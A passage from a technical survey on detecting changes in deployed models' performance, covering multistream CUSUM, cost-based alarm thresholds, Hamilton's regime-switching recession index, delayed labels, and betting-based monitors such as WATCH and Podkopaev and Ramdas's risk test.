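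The opposite approach runs one CUSUM per stream and bases the alarm on the highest score. It works well when a single stream changes but poorly when many do, according to *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* (2023). Halme and Koivunen compared six more elaborate methods on 100 simulated streams, keeping the total evidence fixed while 1, 25, 50 or all 100 streams changed. Methods that discount weak signals were fastest when few streams changed, and a method that estimates all the shifts jointly became more competitive as more streams changed. An operator who expects both kinds of change can run one detector of each type, which raises the threshold by only ln 2.

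Groen, Kapetanios and Price (2009), in *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, measured how many series have to change before monitoring them together works better than monitoring one. Their monitor raises an alarm when the largest of many CUSUMs crosses a boundary that allows for the number of series. In most of their simulations, once about 20% of the series broke together, it did better than a monitor on a single series that was certain to break. Averaging the CUSUMs worked better when most series broke, but its disadvantage when few broke was larger than its advantage when many did.

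They then applied the monitor to 77 components of the UK retail price index, starting in September 2001. The index as a whole never triggered an alarm. The pooled components did, and the alarm came in October 2005 when the monitor modelled normal inflation using only data from before September 2001. A later check found some evidence that average inflation on the index had risen, but it was significant only at the 10% level. Changes in components can offset each other, so a pooled alarm does not prove that the total has changed.

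*Break Risk* (Smith and Timmermann, 2020) reports the most impressive detection delays. It monitors the relation between monthly US stock returns and predictors such as the dividend-price ratio, using 24,743 individual stocks between 1926 and 2015. The model assumes that this relation breaks on the same dates for all stocks but can change differently for each one. It also removes the movement that stocks share with the market, so that correlated stocks aren't counted as independent evidence. This reduced the average correlation between stocks from 0.82 to 0.16.

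Smith and Timmermann imitated real-time use by fitting the model to the first ten years and refitting it each month after that. With the dividend-price ratio as the predictor, they found eight breaks over the whole period. Across four common predictors, the model detected every break within three to eight months. A standard method that looked at one stock at a time found no break for 82% of stocks. The pooled model also significantly improved forecasts of the market's return, unlike Harvey and colleagues' alarms.

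The delay of three to eight months makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Smith and Timmermann measure it from the break dates that the same model estimates with the full data, so breaks it never found are left out. The model also raised some alarms that later data did not confirm. The number of breaks it finds depends on how many are expected in advance. It found eight with a prior expectation of one break per decade, but only five with one per two decades. An operator with 50 customers should not expect the same speed, especially if a change reaches them at different times.

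### Detectors that name the features

Searching 1,000 subgroups was cheap partly because each detector knew what change to look for. If a detector must estimate a separate size of change for each of K features, the cost is much higher. Halme and Koivunen give a lower bound for the worst case, which for large A is roughly

D × delay ≥ ln A + (K/2) × ln ln A

With A = 10,000 and K = 100, the first term is 9.2 and the second is 111. The bound leaves out a constant, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they explain why many high-dimensional methods either compress the data first or assume that only a few features change.

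Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Change Point Detection with Adaptive Thresholding and Interpretability*, take the second route. Their detector divides a moving window of inputs into an older and a newer half. It draws hundreds or thousands of random directions, each a weighted mix of all the features, and measures how far apart the two halves are along each one. If the average distance is unusually large compared with recent steps, the detector raises an alarm. It then names features as follows:

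1. Take the directions along which the halves differ most, and find the feature with the largest average weight in them.
2. Put that feature on the list and replace its new values with its old average.
3. Repeat until the averages of the two halves are about as close as chance would make them.

In one test, researchers shifted the averages of 10 out of 50 features by random amounts up to a set maximum. When the maximum was 0.2, 68% of the ten features the method named were correct, compared with 20% for random guessing. This rose to 87% for a maximum of 0.5 and 95% for a maximum of 2. After the researchers removed the named features, a separate detector that had found the change perfectly no longer found it, so the features the method missed mattered little.

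The third step limits what the method can explain. The dormant feature in the linear example changes while its average stays the same, so the procedure could stop before identifying it. The method also misses the omitted feature, as does any method that monitors only inputs.

On image streams in which nothing changed, the detector gave almost no false alarms at its stricter settings. However, Jacob and colleagues do not guarantee any false-alarm rate, and they warn that the named features describe the change without necessarily causing it. When Giobergia and de Alfaro tested DriftInspector on photographs of faces by blurring the images in one subgroup, that subgroup came only 17th in the ranking. Many of the subgroups above it were narrower versions of the same group, so an engineer reading the list should look for the attributes that the top entries share.

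### Setting the threshold from costs

A threshold implies a judgement about how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a false alarm. Halme and Koivunen describe the classical way to make this explicit, which goes back to Albert Shiryaev's work in the 1960s. The operator minimises

P(false alarm) + λ × average delay

where λ is the cost of one case of delay divided by the cost of one false alarm. For a monitor that restarts after every alarm, a simple version works with four quantities:

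- F is the cost of a false alarm, including the needless stop and staff time.
- H is the harm per case while a change goes undetected.
- M is the average number of cases between real changes.
- D is the evidence per case after a change.

The average cost per case is then about

F/A + H × delay/M

Raising A makes the first term smaller and the second larger, because the delay grows by about ln(A)/D. The total is lowest at

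A = F × M × D / H

Suppose an insurer uses a model to decide claims, and the subgroup example describes its worst plausible failure. Each wrong decision costs $2,000. The change adds 0.45 errors per 100 claims, so H = 0.0045 × $2,000 = $9 per claim. After an alarm, the insurer switches to manual processing for a few hours, which costs $4,000, and staff spend ten hours on the investigation at $100 an hour, so F = $5,000. Such a change happens about once every 200,000 claims. Only 1% of claims provide evidence, so D per claim is 0.01 × 0.83 = 0.0083. The best average run length is

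A = 5,000 × 200,000 × 0.0083 / 9 ≈ 920,000 claims

With 1,000 candidate subgroups, this gives a threshold of about 16.0, almost the same as in the first table. The next table compares it with a much lower and a much higher threshold. All costs are averages per real change.

| Average run length | Detection delay | Cost of delay | False alarms | Cost of false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
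| 10,000 claims | 1,390 claims | $12,500 | 20 | $100,000 | $112,500 |
| 920,000 claims | 1,930 claims | $17,400 | 0.2 | $1,100 | $18,500 |
| 100 million claims | 2,500 claims | $22,500 | 0.002 | $10 | $22,500 |

Setting the threshold too high does much less harm here than setting it too low. The inputs can also be rough. If changes are twice as frequent as the insurer thought, the best run length halves, but the threshold falls by only ln 2 ≈ 0.7 and the delay by about 80 claims. Waiting for labels adds the same harm at every threshold, so it does not affect the choice.

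If a false alarm only triggers a quick retraining, as in Rombouts and Wilms's monitor, and costs $5, the same formula gives a run length of about 900 claims. But staff who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore them, and a real failure then lasts much longer than the formula assumes. The operator can cap alarms at the number staff will reliably investigate, even if the formula recommends more.

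The formula also assumes that every case of delay does the same harm. If harm compounds, for example because other systems learn from the model's mistakes, late detection does disproportionate harm. For harm that grows by a factor β with each case, Halme and Koivunen describe a modified CUSUM that adds ln β to the score at every step. The operator then chooses the threshold that gives the required run length.

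### Testing the monitor before use

Before relying on a monitor, the operator should run it on data in which nothing changed and count the alarms. The data should come from a stable period that was not used to set the baselines or thresholds, and labels should reach the monitor with the same delay as in practice.

Even if a monitor processes n cases without a false alarm, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. To confirm an average of 920,000 claims between false alarms, the insurer would need almost 2.8 million unchanged claims without an alarm. With fewer claims, it can count false alarms at several lower thresholds, where they are common, and extrapolate. Raising the threshold by one point should divide the number of false alarms by about e (2.7). If the number falls more slowly, the errors are probably clustered. Even a long record can mislead. The Sahm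 rule, a US recession indicator with a strong history, gave a false alarm in 2024.

The operator next tests the monitor by introducing changes of known size. For example, to raise a subgroup's error rate from 5% to 50%, the operator picks a random start time and turns a random 47% of the subgroup's correct predictions from then on into errors. Repeating this for different subgroups and sizes shows how often the monitor detects each change and how long it takes. With 50 repetitions, a detection rate of 90% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a serious weakness.

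Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) provide a good template for setting the threshold in *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*. For each subgroup size, they ran 100 simulations of a loan-approval model, half with a planted change and half without. They used 30% of the runs to decide how many detections should count as an alarm, and measured performance only on the rest. If they had used the same runs for both, the threshold would have fit chance patterns in those runs, and the results would have looked too good.

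All four standard detectors tested were nearly perfect when the change affected at least about 10% of cases, but none was satisfactory for smaller subgroups. In one run, accuracy fell to zero in a subgroup with 2% of the cases, while overall accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. False alarms were no more frequent for small subgroups than for large ones, so testing only on unchanged data would not have revealed this weakness in the detectors.

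Planted changes can still be easier to detect than real failures. Real failures often produce bursts of errors, which are harder to separate from normal variation than independent random errors, so some tests should plant errors in clusters. A change planted in a subgroup defined by recorded features can also be too easy to find, because the search is designed to find such subgroups. To imitate a change that depends on an unrecorded feature, the operator can plant one that depends on a recorded feature and hide that feature from the monitor. If the monitor still finds the change, other features carry some of the same information. If it misses the change, it could also miss a similar one that depends on a feature nobody recorded.

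## Using a regime-switching model

A regime-switching model treats conditions that come and go as repeat visits to the same few regimes. It learns what each regime looks like and keeps a running estimate of which one the system is in. For example, a delivery firm may have a strike every few years, and depot closures may affect its delivery times only during a strike. The model would treat each strike as a return to the same regime, whereas CUSUM and related methods detect departures from one normal state and don't model the return of earlier conditions.

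*A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989) developed the standard version and applied it to US recessions. In that model, the average growth rate depends on a hidden state, or regime, and each quarter's growth also depends on how far growth in previous quarters was from the averages for their own regimes. Hamilton has published a simpler version every quarter since 2005 on the economics blog Econbrowser. It uses only GDP growth, so readers can follow it by hand.

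### The two-step filter

The simpler model has a hidden state (expansion or recession), a probability of staying in each state, and one distribution of growth per state. Hamilton, in *The Econbrowser Recession Indicator Index*, gives the current parameters:

| | Expansion | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth, annual rate | 3.88% | −1.52% |
| Variance of growth | 10.18 | 10.18 |
| Probability that the state continues next quarter | 0.944 | 0.696 |

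These probabilities imply that an expansion lasts about 18 quarters on average and a recession about three. In the long run, the economy spends 15.6% of quarters in recession.

Let Pₜ be the probability that quarter t is in recession, given growth up to and including that quarter. The filter has two steps. It first predicts the state from the previous quarter's probability:

ξₜ = 0.696 × Pₜ₋₁ + 0.056 × (1 − Pₜ₋₁)

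It then updates the prediction by Bayes' rule once the growth figure yₜ arrives, where f_R and f_E are the normal densities for recession and expansion:

Pₜ = ξₜ f_R(yₜ) / [ ξₜ f_R(yₜ) + (1 − ξₜ) f_E(yₜ) ]

The second step is easier to do by hand with odds, because you only multiply the predicted odds of recession by the likelihood ratio L = f_R/f_E. With these parameters, ln L = 0.626 − 0.530y. Growth below 1.18%, halfway between the two averages, raises the odds of recession.

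The following example uses growth as the US Bureau of Economic Analysis first reported it, in *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter 2007 (advance)* (2008), and in its advance releases for the first, second and third quarters of 2008. The filter starts in the third quarter of 2007 with the long-run probability of 15.6%. Growth for that quarter then stood at 4.9%, which lowers the probability to 2.5%. For the fourth quarter, the steps are:

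1. Predict: 0.696 × 0.025 + 0.056 × 0.975 = 0.072, which is odds of 0.078.
2. Update: growth of 0.6% gives L = 1.36, so the odds become 0.078 × 1.36 = 0.106 and the probability 9.6%.

| Quarter | Growth | Predicted | L | Updated | Revised after next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007:Q3 | 4.9% | 15.6% | 0.14 | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 2007:Q4 | 0.6% | 7.2% | 1.36 | 9.6% | 11.5% |
| 2008:Q1 | 0.6% | 11.8% | 1.36 | 15.4% | 12.6% |
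| 2008:Q2 | 1.9% | 15.5% | 0.68 | 11.1% | 17.7% |
| 2008:Q3 | −0.3% | 12.7% | 2.19 | 24.2% | 65.0% |
| 2008:Q4 | −3.8% | 21.2% | 14.0 | 79.0% | |

The last column uses the fact that recessions persist, so a terrible quarter also makes it more likely that the quarter before was in recession. This is called *smoothing*. If L is the likelihood ratio of the next quarter's growth, smoothing multiplies the odds for the current quarter by

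(0.696 L + 0.304) / (0.056 L + 0.944)

For the third quarter of 2008, the odds go from 0.32 to 0.32 × 5.81 = 1.86, which is a probability of 65%.

The Econbrowser index is this smoothed probability. When it rises above 67%, Hamilton announces a recession and uses the smoothed probabilities of all earlier quarters to date its start. The announcement stands until the index falls below 33%.

### Why the published index was higher

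The hand calculation gives a value just below the threshold. But on 30 January 2009, the day the −3.8% figure came out, Econbrowser's *Oh yes it's a recession all right* (2009) reported an index of 88.4% and announced that a recession had begun in the fourth quarter of 2007.

Most of the gap comes from the parameters, which Hamilton re-estimated with every GDP release until 2020. *Calling Recessions in Real Time* (Hamilton, 2010) reports the estimates from data up to mid-2004. They put average growth at 4.62% in expansions and −0.48% in recessions, with a standard deviation of 3.34 and continuation probabilities of 0.92 and 0.74. With those numbers, the growth figures in the table give an index of 87%. Growth below about 2.1% counted as evidence of recession under those estimates, so the weak quarters of early 2008 raised the probability more.

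With the current parameters, the call would have come a quarter later, in April 2009, unless growth had recovered to about 3.4%. A monitor of this kind therefore depends on a learned estimate of normal conditions, which can go out of date or change as new data come in.

The parameters can be estimated without labelled recessions. The denominator in the update step is the model's probability density for yₜ given the earlier data. Multiplying these densities over all quarters gives the likelihood of the whole record, and Hamilton picks the parameters that maximise it. The 2004 estimates used only GDP, yet they are close to the averages for officially dated expansions and recessions (4.5% and −1.2%). An operator can likewise fit regimes to a log without first labelling each case's regime, although checking the result against any episodes with known dates is wise.

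### The index's record

The official dates come from a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which often takes a long time to decide. It announced the end of the 2001 recession 20 months after the fact. The table compares its announcements with the index's calls:

| Official peak | Official announcement | Index's call | Start according to the index | Type of call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
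| 1980:Q1 | June 1980 | November 1979 | 1979:Q2 | Simulated |
| 1981:Q3 | January 1982 | February 1982 | 1981:Q2 | Simulated |
| 1990:Q3 | April 1991 | February 1991 | 1989:Q4 | Simulated |
| 2001:Q1 | November 2001 | February 2002 | 2001:Q1 | Simulated |
| 2007:Q4 | December 2008 | 30 January 2009 | 2007:Q4 | Public |
| 2019:Q4 | 8 June 2020 | 30 July 2020 | 2020:Q1 | Public |

The index was a month or two behind the committee on both public calls that a recession had started, but it did better at recognising recoveries. Its call that the recession had ended came in April 2010, and the committee had still not decided when Hamilton wrote the survey that July.

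Hamilton's survey generously counts the recession call made in November 1979 as a seven-month lead over the committee. The call came before the official peak and dated the recession to a period that the committee considers an expansion, so one could just as well describe it as a false alarm that a real recession happened to follow.

The index has given no false alarms in public so far. It rose to 11.7% for the first quarter of 2025 and fell back to 2.7% for the second, which Econbrowser's *Good news from the GDP report* (2025) took as settling the worry that a recession had started. For the first quarter of 2026 it was 7.0%, according to Hamilton's *GDP-Based Recession Indicator Index*. But the record contains only about 76 quarters outside recessions, so by the 3/n rule the true rate could be as high as one false alarm every 25 quarters.

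### Simulated and public calls

There are three ways to test a monitor on past data, each harder than the last. The easiest is to fit the model to the whole record and check whether it identifies the recessions. The model then benefits from parameters estimated with later data and from growth figures that statisticians have since corrected.

A *simulated real-time* test removes both advantages. For each past date, the analyst takes the data as published at that time, estimates the parameters from only those data and records what the model would have concluded. Marcelle Chauvet and Hamilton ran this test in *Dating Business Cycle Turning Points* (2006) and got considerably less reliable results than with revised data. This is why the index for each quarter is calculated only after the next quarter's growth figure is available.

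Revisions to GDP figures can be large compared with the signal. At the end of January 2002, the published figures showed little sign of the 2001 recession, but by late 2002 the revised figures showed three successive quarters of falling GDP in 2001. Growth for the second quarter of 2008 was instead revised up from 1.9% to 3.3%, then down to 2.8%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product and Corporate Profits, Second Quarter 2008 (final)* (2008). In the hand calculation, these revisions alone would move that quarter's updated probability from 11% to 6% and then to 7%.

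Even in a careful simulation, the designer already knows when the recessions happened. Someone who tries several models and keeps the one that did best has used that knowledge, even if each run was limited to old data. Public calls avoid this problem because nobody can change the model after seeing the answer. Only the last two calls in the table above were public.

AI operators face the same problem when their labels change. An insurer may record a claim as correctly refused, then reverse the decision on appeal six months later. If it tests a monitor on the corrected labels, the monitor will appear to detect changes sooner than it would have in use. The insurer needs to keep dated copies of its labels. It can also create its own equivalent of a public record by logging the monitor's alarms for some months before anyone acts on them.

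### Chauvet and Piger's monthly model

More data can speed up detection. Chauvet and Jeremy Piger use four monthly series instead of quarterly GDP: industrial production, personal income, sales and employment. Their model assumes that all four partly reflect one unobserved business-cycle factor c, which behaves differently in recession and expansion:

cₜ = α(Sₜ) + φcₜ₋₁ + noise

Here Sₜ is the hidden state, α takes one value in each state, and φ measures how much of last month's level carries over. Each series is a multiple of c plus its own movements.

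Piger has posted the model's recession probabilities since August 2006. According to Hamilton's survey, the probability for the latest month first passed 50% in the report of 1 November 2008, which covered data for August. It rose to 99.2% for September, then fell to 16.1% for October because production and income had started growing again. Anyone who looked only at the latest reading would have thought the recession was probably over, but it lasted until the middle of 2009.

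Chauvet and Piger had anticipated this sort of jump. Their rule signals a recession only after the recession probability has been above 80% for three consecutive months, and it uses smoothed probabilities for earlier months. The October data met this condition for July, August and September, even though the probability for October was 16.1%. The rule would have signalled on 1 January 2009 that a recession had begun in February 2008. That was only a month earlier than the GDP index, and the start date was slightly too late.

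Some models were faster. Chauvet used a related model with payroll data to announce in April 2008 that a recession had started the previous December. Hamilton's own model of the unemployment rate put the probability at 95% in early September 2008. Another of Hamilton's models, which used employment in 48 states, put it close to 100% by April 2008. Hamilton does not trust that model on future data because it assumed the states were independent apart from shared recessions, and so counted much of the same evidence many times. The unemployment model's weakness is that unemployment behaves differently as the population changes. A developer choosing among monitors after a failure will be tempted to pick whichever one happened to detect it first, and Hamilton's caution about these models seems right.

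### Comparing the delay with the limit

With the current parameters, the average evidence from a recession quarter is

D = (3.88 + 1.52)² / (2 × 10.18) = 1.43

A detector with one false alarm per 100 quarters needs about 3.2 quarters to detect a recession, according to the earlier formula ln(A)/D. The index needed growth figures for five quarters, from the last quarter of 2007 to the last quarter of 2008, and the final figure arrived a month after its quarter ended.

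The extra delay was mostly bad luck with the data. Four typical recession quarters would have provided total evidence of 5.7, but the first four of this recession provided only 1.0, because growth averaged 0.7%. The committee's evidence was also unclear at first. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) describes one of its main income measures as zigzagging slightly below its peak until June 2008. A CUSUM would not have helped, because to raise an alarm in October 2008 it would have needed a threshold of about 1, which gives a false alarm roughly every 11 quarters.

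The filter can miss a small, lasting decline that a CUSUM would catch. Because recessions in the model tend to end soon, the prediction step moves the probability of recession 36% of the way back towards 15.6% every quarter. If growth stayed at 0.6% forever, the updated probability would level off at about 34% and never trigger a call. A CUSUM with the same two distributions would rise by 0.31 each quarter and eventually reach any threshold. An operator who is worried about small, lasting declines in accuracy should run a CUSUM alongside the filter.

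### When the approach suits AI systems

A regime-switching model is useful when conditions recur but the operator can't observe them directly. For example, a tutoring system may have different users in term time and in the holidays, but its operator may not know which of them are students. If the date determines the condition, the operator can give the model the date. Often the date is only a partial guide, as with a flu season that starts in a different week each year. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) describes models in which the probability of switching can depend on other variables, so it could rise every autumn.

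Unlike a plain alarm, the filter also helps the operator predict the next case, because the operator can keep a prediction rule for each regime and weight each rule by its regime's probability. Suppose the omitted feature z from the linear example matters only during strikes, when y = 2x + 3z + e. Before the next case, the firm puts the probability of a strike at 10%. The case has z = +1 and a residual of 2.4. The expected residual is 3 during a strike and 0 otherwise, so the likelihood ratio is exp[(2.4² − 0.6²)/2] = 14.9, and the probability of a strike rises to 62%. If strikes last for many cases, the best forecast for the next case is about 2x + 1.9z. Once the strike ends, the weight on z falls again without retraining.

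This requires a log that contains z and several earlier strikes. The US estimates up to 2004 drew on 45 recession quarters, and an operator who has seen only one short episode can't say much about how long the next one will last.

The operator must also decide how many regimes to allow. Adding one always improves the fit, and the usual likelihood-ratio test doesn't apply, because if there is only one regime, the switching probabilities have no true values to estimate. One solution in Hamilton's 2016 survey is to simulate many datasets from the fitted one-regime model and check how often a test for switching gives a result at least as strong as the one from the real data.

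### A regime that the model has never seen

The filter's probabilities always add up to one across the regimes it knows. They depend on how well each regime explains the data compared with the others, so one regime can have a probability close to one even if all of them explain the data badly.

This happened in 2020, when GDP fell at an annual rate of 32.9% in the second quarter. Econbrowser's *Record-breaking drop in GDP* (2020) describes the fall as a ten-sigma event. Under the current parameters, it is almost ten standard deviations below the average for recessions, so a typical recession would practically never produce it. But it is even further from the average for expansions, and the index for the first quarter came out at 97.1%. The model correctly identified a recession because the new regime resembled an extreme version of a known one.

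Re-estimating the parameters would have caused more trouble, because the best fit would have given that single quarter its own regime. With only two regimes, the model would then have grouped ordinary recessions with expansions, and the index could no longer have been used to distinguish them. Hamilton considered adding a third regime for the one quarter but decided to freeze the parameters instead. Freezing them prevents an outlier from distorting the monitor, but it also prevents the monitor from adapting to later, more ordinary changes.

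A new failure in an AI system is more dangerous when it resembles normal operation. Suppose an operator has fitted two regimes to a model's errors, a normal one with a 5% error rate and an outage with 20%, and a new problem raises the rate to 10%. As with the CUSUM designed for a rise to 20%, the evidence favours an outage on average only if the error rate exceeds about 11%. The filter will therefore usually report normal operation even though errors have doubled.

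The remedy is to monitor the denominator of the update step as well, since it measures how well the whole model predicted the latest data. For GDP, a simple rule would be to raise a separate alarm whenever growth is more than four standard deviations from every regime's average. A single error is never that surprising, so for error rates the operator needs to look at many cases together, for example with a CUSUM designed to detect a rise from 5% to 10%.

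Some models expect each regime to be new. In Siddhartha Chib's version from 1998, which Hamilton's 2016 survey describes, the system can only move forward to regimes it has not visited before. With a single possible change, this brings the filter back to an earlier detector. If ρ is the probability that the change happens at the next case, and the new regime never ends, the odds O that it has happened follow

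Oₙ = [ (Oₙ₋₁ + ρ) / (1 − ρ) ] × L

Dividing O by ρ and letting ρ shrink towards zero gives the Shiryaev–Roberts rule. A model like Chib's suits permanent changes, but past data don't show what the next regime will look like, so forecasting beyond the next change requires further assumptions.

### Hidden states inside a language model

Researchers have also started to fit regime-switching models to the internal activations of AI systems. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) splits a language model's written reasoning into sentences and records the activations at the last token of each sentence. It then compresses these activations and fits a model in which a small number of hidden states persist from sentence to sentence and govern how the activations change.

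The study analyses how language models reason and does not test an alarm. But the same filter could in principle track the states while a model is writing, long before any labels are available. An operator would first have to learn from labelled cases which states tend to precede bad answers. The filter would also still assign any kind of reasoning absent from the fitted data to one of the familiar states.

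## Monitoring when labels are few or late

The detection delays so far count labelled cases, but an operator also has to wait for the labels and often gets them for only some cases. Suppose r cases arrive per day, each label takes L days, the operator labels a random share q of cases, and the detector needs n labelled cases. The number of cases between the change and the alarm is then about

Total delay = rL + n/q

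The insurer that searched 1,000 subgroups needed about 1,930 labelled claims to detect its worst plausible failure. If it handles 1,000 claims a day and labels take 30 days to arrive, it will process about 31,930 claims before detecting the failure. At $9 of harm per claim, the wait for labels costs $270,000, compared with $17,400 for the detection itself. Getting labels sooner would therefore help much more than improving the detector. If staff review a random 10% of claims within five days, the insurer will process about 24,300 claims before detection: 19,300 to collect enough labels at the lower sampling rate, and 5,000 while waiting for the reviews.

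*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated late labels for a mental-health classifier over 20 time steps. The detector raised an alarm if precision fell by more than 5%. With instant labels, the alarm came soon after the model began to deteriorate. A delay of one week (4 steps) pushed the alarm back by several steps. With a delay of one month (18 steps), the detector never raised an alarm, but this is weak evidence about the detector because the first label arrived when the simulation was almost over.

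Late labels can also mislead. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), a random delay only makes estimated performance lag behind true performance, but the estimate becomes biased if the model's decision or the outcome affects which labels arrive. Suppose a bank's customers report fraudulent payments within days, while the bank treats a payment as legitimate only after 60 days without a complaint. Every confirmed case among last week's approved payments is then a fraud, so the model's error rate on confirmed cases is 100%. The bank should instead compare the share of last week's payments that customers have already reported with the share they had reported for earlier weeks' payments at the same age. For cases that never get a label, such as loan applicants a lender turns down, the only direct remedy is to approve a small random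 share of them.

### Betting that the data have changed

When labels are scarce, operators want to check the evidence after every new one. As Chu and colleagues showed, repeating an ordinary test in this way eventually produces a false alarm. A different kind of detector allows checks at any time. It imagines a bettor who starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes it on the data having changed, at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. The bettor can't borrow, so wealth never falls below zero. *Ville's inequality*, from 1939, then states that

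P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c, if nothing has changed

To see why, suppose the bettor stops as soon as wealth reaches c. In a fair game, no stopping rule can raise average wealth above 1. If the probability of reaching c were more than 1/c, average wealth would exceed c × 1/c = 1, which is impossible. An operator who raises an alarm when wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often they check.

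A process whose expected next value equals its current value is called a *martingale*, and a *conformal test martingale* builds such a bet for almost any model. It works as follows:

1. Give each labelled case a strangeness score v, for example the size of the model's error.
2. Compare the new case's score with n earlier scores. Its p-value is the share of all n + 1 scores that are higher, with ties broken at random: p = (number higher + u × number equal) / (n + 1), where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and the new case counts as equal to itself.
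3. Before seeing p, choose a bet ε. The bet multiplies wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5).
4. Multiply these factors together and raise an alarm when wealth reaches c.

If nothing has changed, the new case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so p is uniform between 0 and 1 and the factor averages 1. A bettor who expects larger errors chooses ε = −1. If 4 of 99 earlier errors are larger than the new one and u is 0.5, p is 0.045 and wealth is multiplied by 1.455. A p of 0.5 leaves wealth unchanged, and a p of 0.9 cuts it to 60% of its previous value.

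In the linear example, an omitted feature changes the residual from e to 3z + e. With plenty of earlier scores, a bettor who chooses ε = −1 from the moment of the change needs about 13 labelled cases to reach a wealth of 100. If bets are limited to between −1 and 1, each case can multiply wealth by at most 1.5, so any bettor would need at least 12 cases.

Like a CUSUM without resets, a constant bet of −1 is slow to detect a late change. After 1,000 uneventful cases, detection would take about 130 cases instead of 13. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the starting wealth among five strategies that switch between bets of −1, 0 and 1 at different rates. One of the five always splits its wealth equally among the three bets, so its gains and losses cancel and total wealth never falls below 0.2.

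### A lifetime guarantee or an average run length

Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Prinster and colleagues instead control the average run length, the expected time until a false alarm, by applying the Shiryaev–Roberts rule to the bettor's wealth.

The choice between the two guarantees depends on what an alarm triggers. Occasional false alarms are tolerable if an alarm only starts a quick check. If an alarm shuts down a hospital's diagnostic system, it may be more appropriate to limit the chance of any false alarm over the system's lifetime to 1%. Meeting this stricter guarantee usually slows detection somewhat, and the guarantee covers only one run of the monitor.

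### Tracking the risk of a deployed model

A test martingale looks for any change in the scores, including harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test directly whether the model has become worse by more than the operator is willing to accept. The operator chooses a loss with a fixed range, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The model's *risk* is its expected loss. Their rule raises an alarm when

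L(t) > U + tolerance

U is an upper confidence bound on the risk before deployment. L(t) is a lower confidence bound, valid for all t simultaneously, on the average risk over the first t cases after deployment. If each bound fails with probability at most 0.5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

The method assumes only that the loss has a limited range and that cases are independent. It can handle a distribution that keeps drifting after deployment, and labels that arrive late in batches, if the operator updates L(t) with each batch. The operator can also replace the right-hand side with a fixed limit, for example to get an alarm when accuracy falls below 80%.

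Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits and set a tolerance of 10 percentage points. They tried three distortions: blurring the digits, drawing a zigzag across them, and shifting and warping them. Only the last consistently did enough damage to trigger the alarm, although people might well find the shifted digits easiest to read. In a second experiment, a model output a set of possible labels for each photograph, and only the densest of three levels of fog consistently made these sets miss the true label too often.

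The confidence bounds make the real tolerance larger than the stated one. With 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured risk in one of their simulations, so a stated tolerance of 5 points required evidence of a rise of about 7.5 points.

The basic test is also slow to detect late changes because it averages over all cases since deployment. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% for 9,000 cases, which then rises to 20%, and the tolerance is 5 points. The average passes 10% only after another 4,500 cases, even if the operator knows every error rate exactly. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and responding to the first alarm. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average number of cases before a false alarm is at least 1/δ. However, the computing time grows with the square of the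 number of cases.

### WATCH

Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to ignore mild covariate shift while still using the fast test martingale. Suppose the share of patients under 40 rises from 30% to 60%, but outcomes at any given age stay the same. When WATCH calculates p-values, it weights each earlier patient under 40 by 2 and the rest by 0.57. The new errors are then compared with errors from a group with the same age mix, so the p-values stay uniform.

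WATCH estimates these weights from the inputs with a classifier that it keeps updating. A second martingale monitors the inputs alone and triggers reweighting when its wealth passes a set level. After that, an alarm from the main martingale means either that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed or that the inputs have moved too far for reweighting to work. Comparing the two martingales helps to diagnose the cause. With the dormant feature, it would be the second cause, because no earlier case had z at +1 or −1 and reweighting earlier cases can't make up for that.

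In a test on US medical expenditure data, the later cases included more young and highly educated patients. The model's prediction intervals contained the true outcome more often than before, yet the ordinary martingale raised an alarm, while WATCH did not.

To test detection speed, Prinster and colleagues simulated concept shifts by changing the outcomes depending on certain inputs. The table gives the average number of cases from the change to the alarm, over 200 runs. In the 1% columns, the methods limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. In the others, they guarantee an average of 20,000 cases before a false alarm. "Risk test" is Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which in the last column starts a new test at every case.

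| Dataset | WATCH, 1% | Risk test, 1% | WATCH, run length 20,000 | Risk test, run length 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With a lifetime guarantee, WATCH detected changes more than three times as fast as the risk test. With a guaranteed run length, its advantage was much smaller, and the two methods were practically equal on the bike-sharing data. WATCH still needed much less computing time, taking 0.7 seconds in a similar experiment on the medical data, compared with 82 seconds for the risk test.

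The comparison also favours WATCH because its martingale used the rank of every error, which contains more information per label than the risk test's record of whether each outcome fell outside the model's prediction interval. But that sensitivity also means WATCH can raise an alarm about a change that makes errors smaller, and it has no setting for how much harm is acceptable. The risk test is better for an operator who can accept 3 extra errors per 100 cases.

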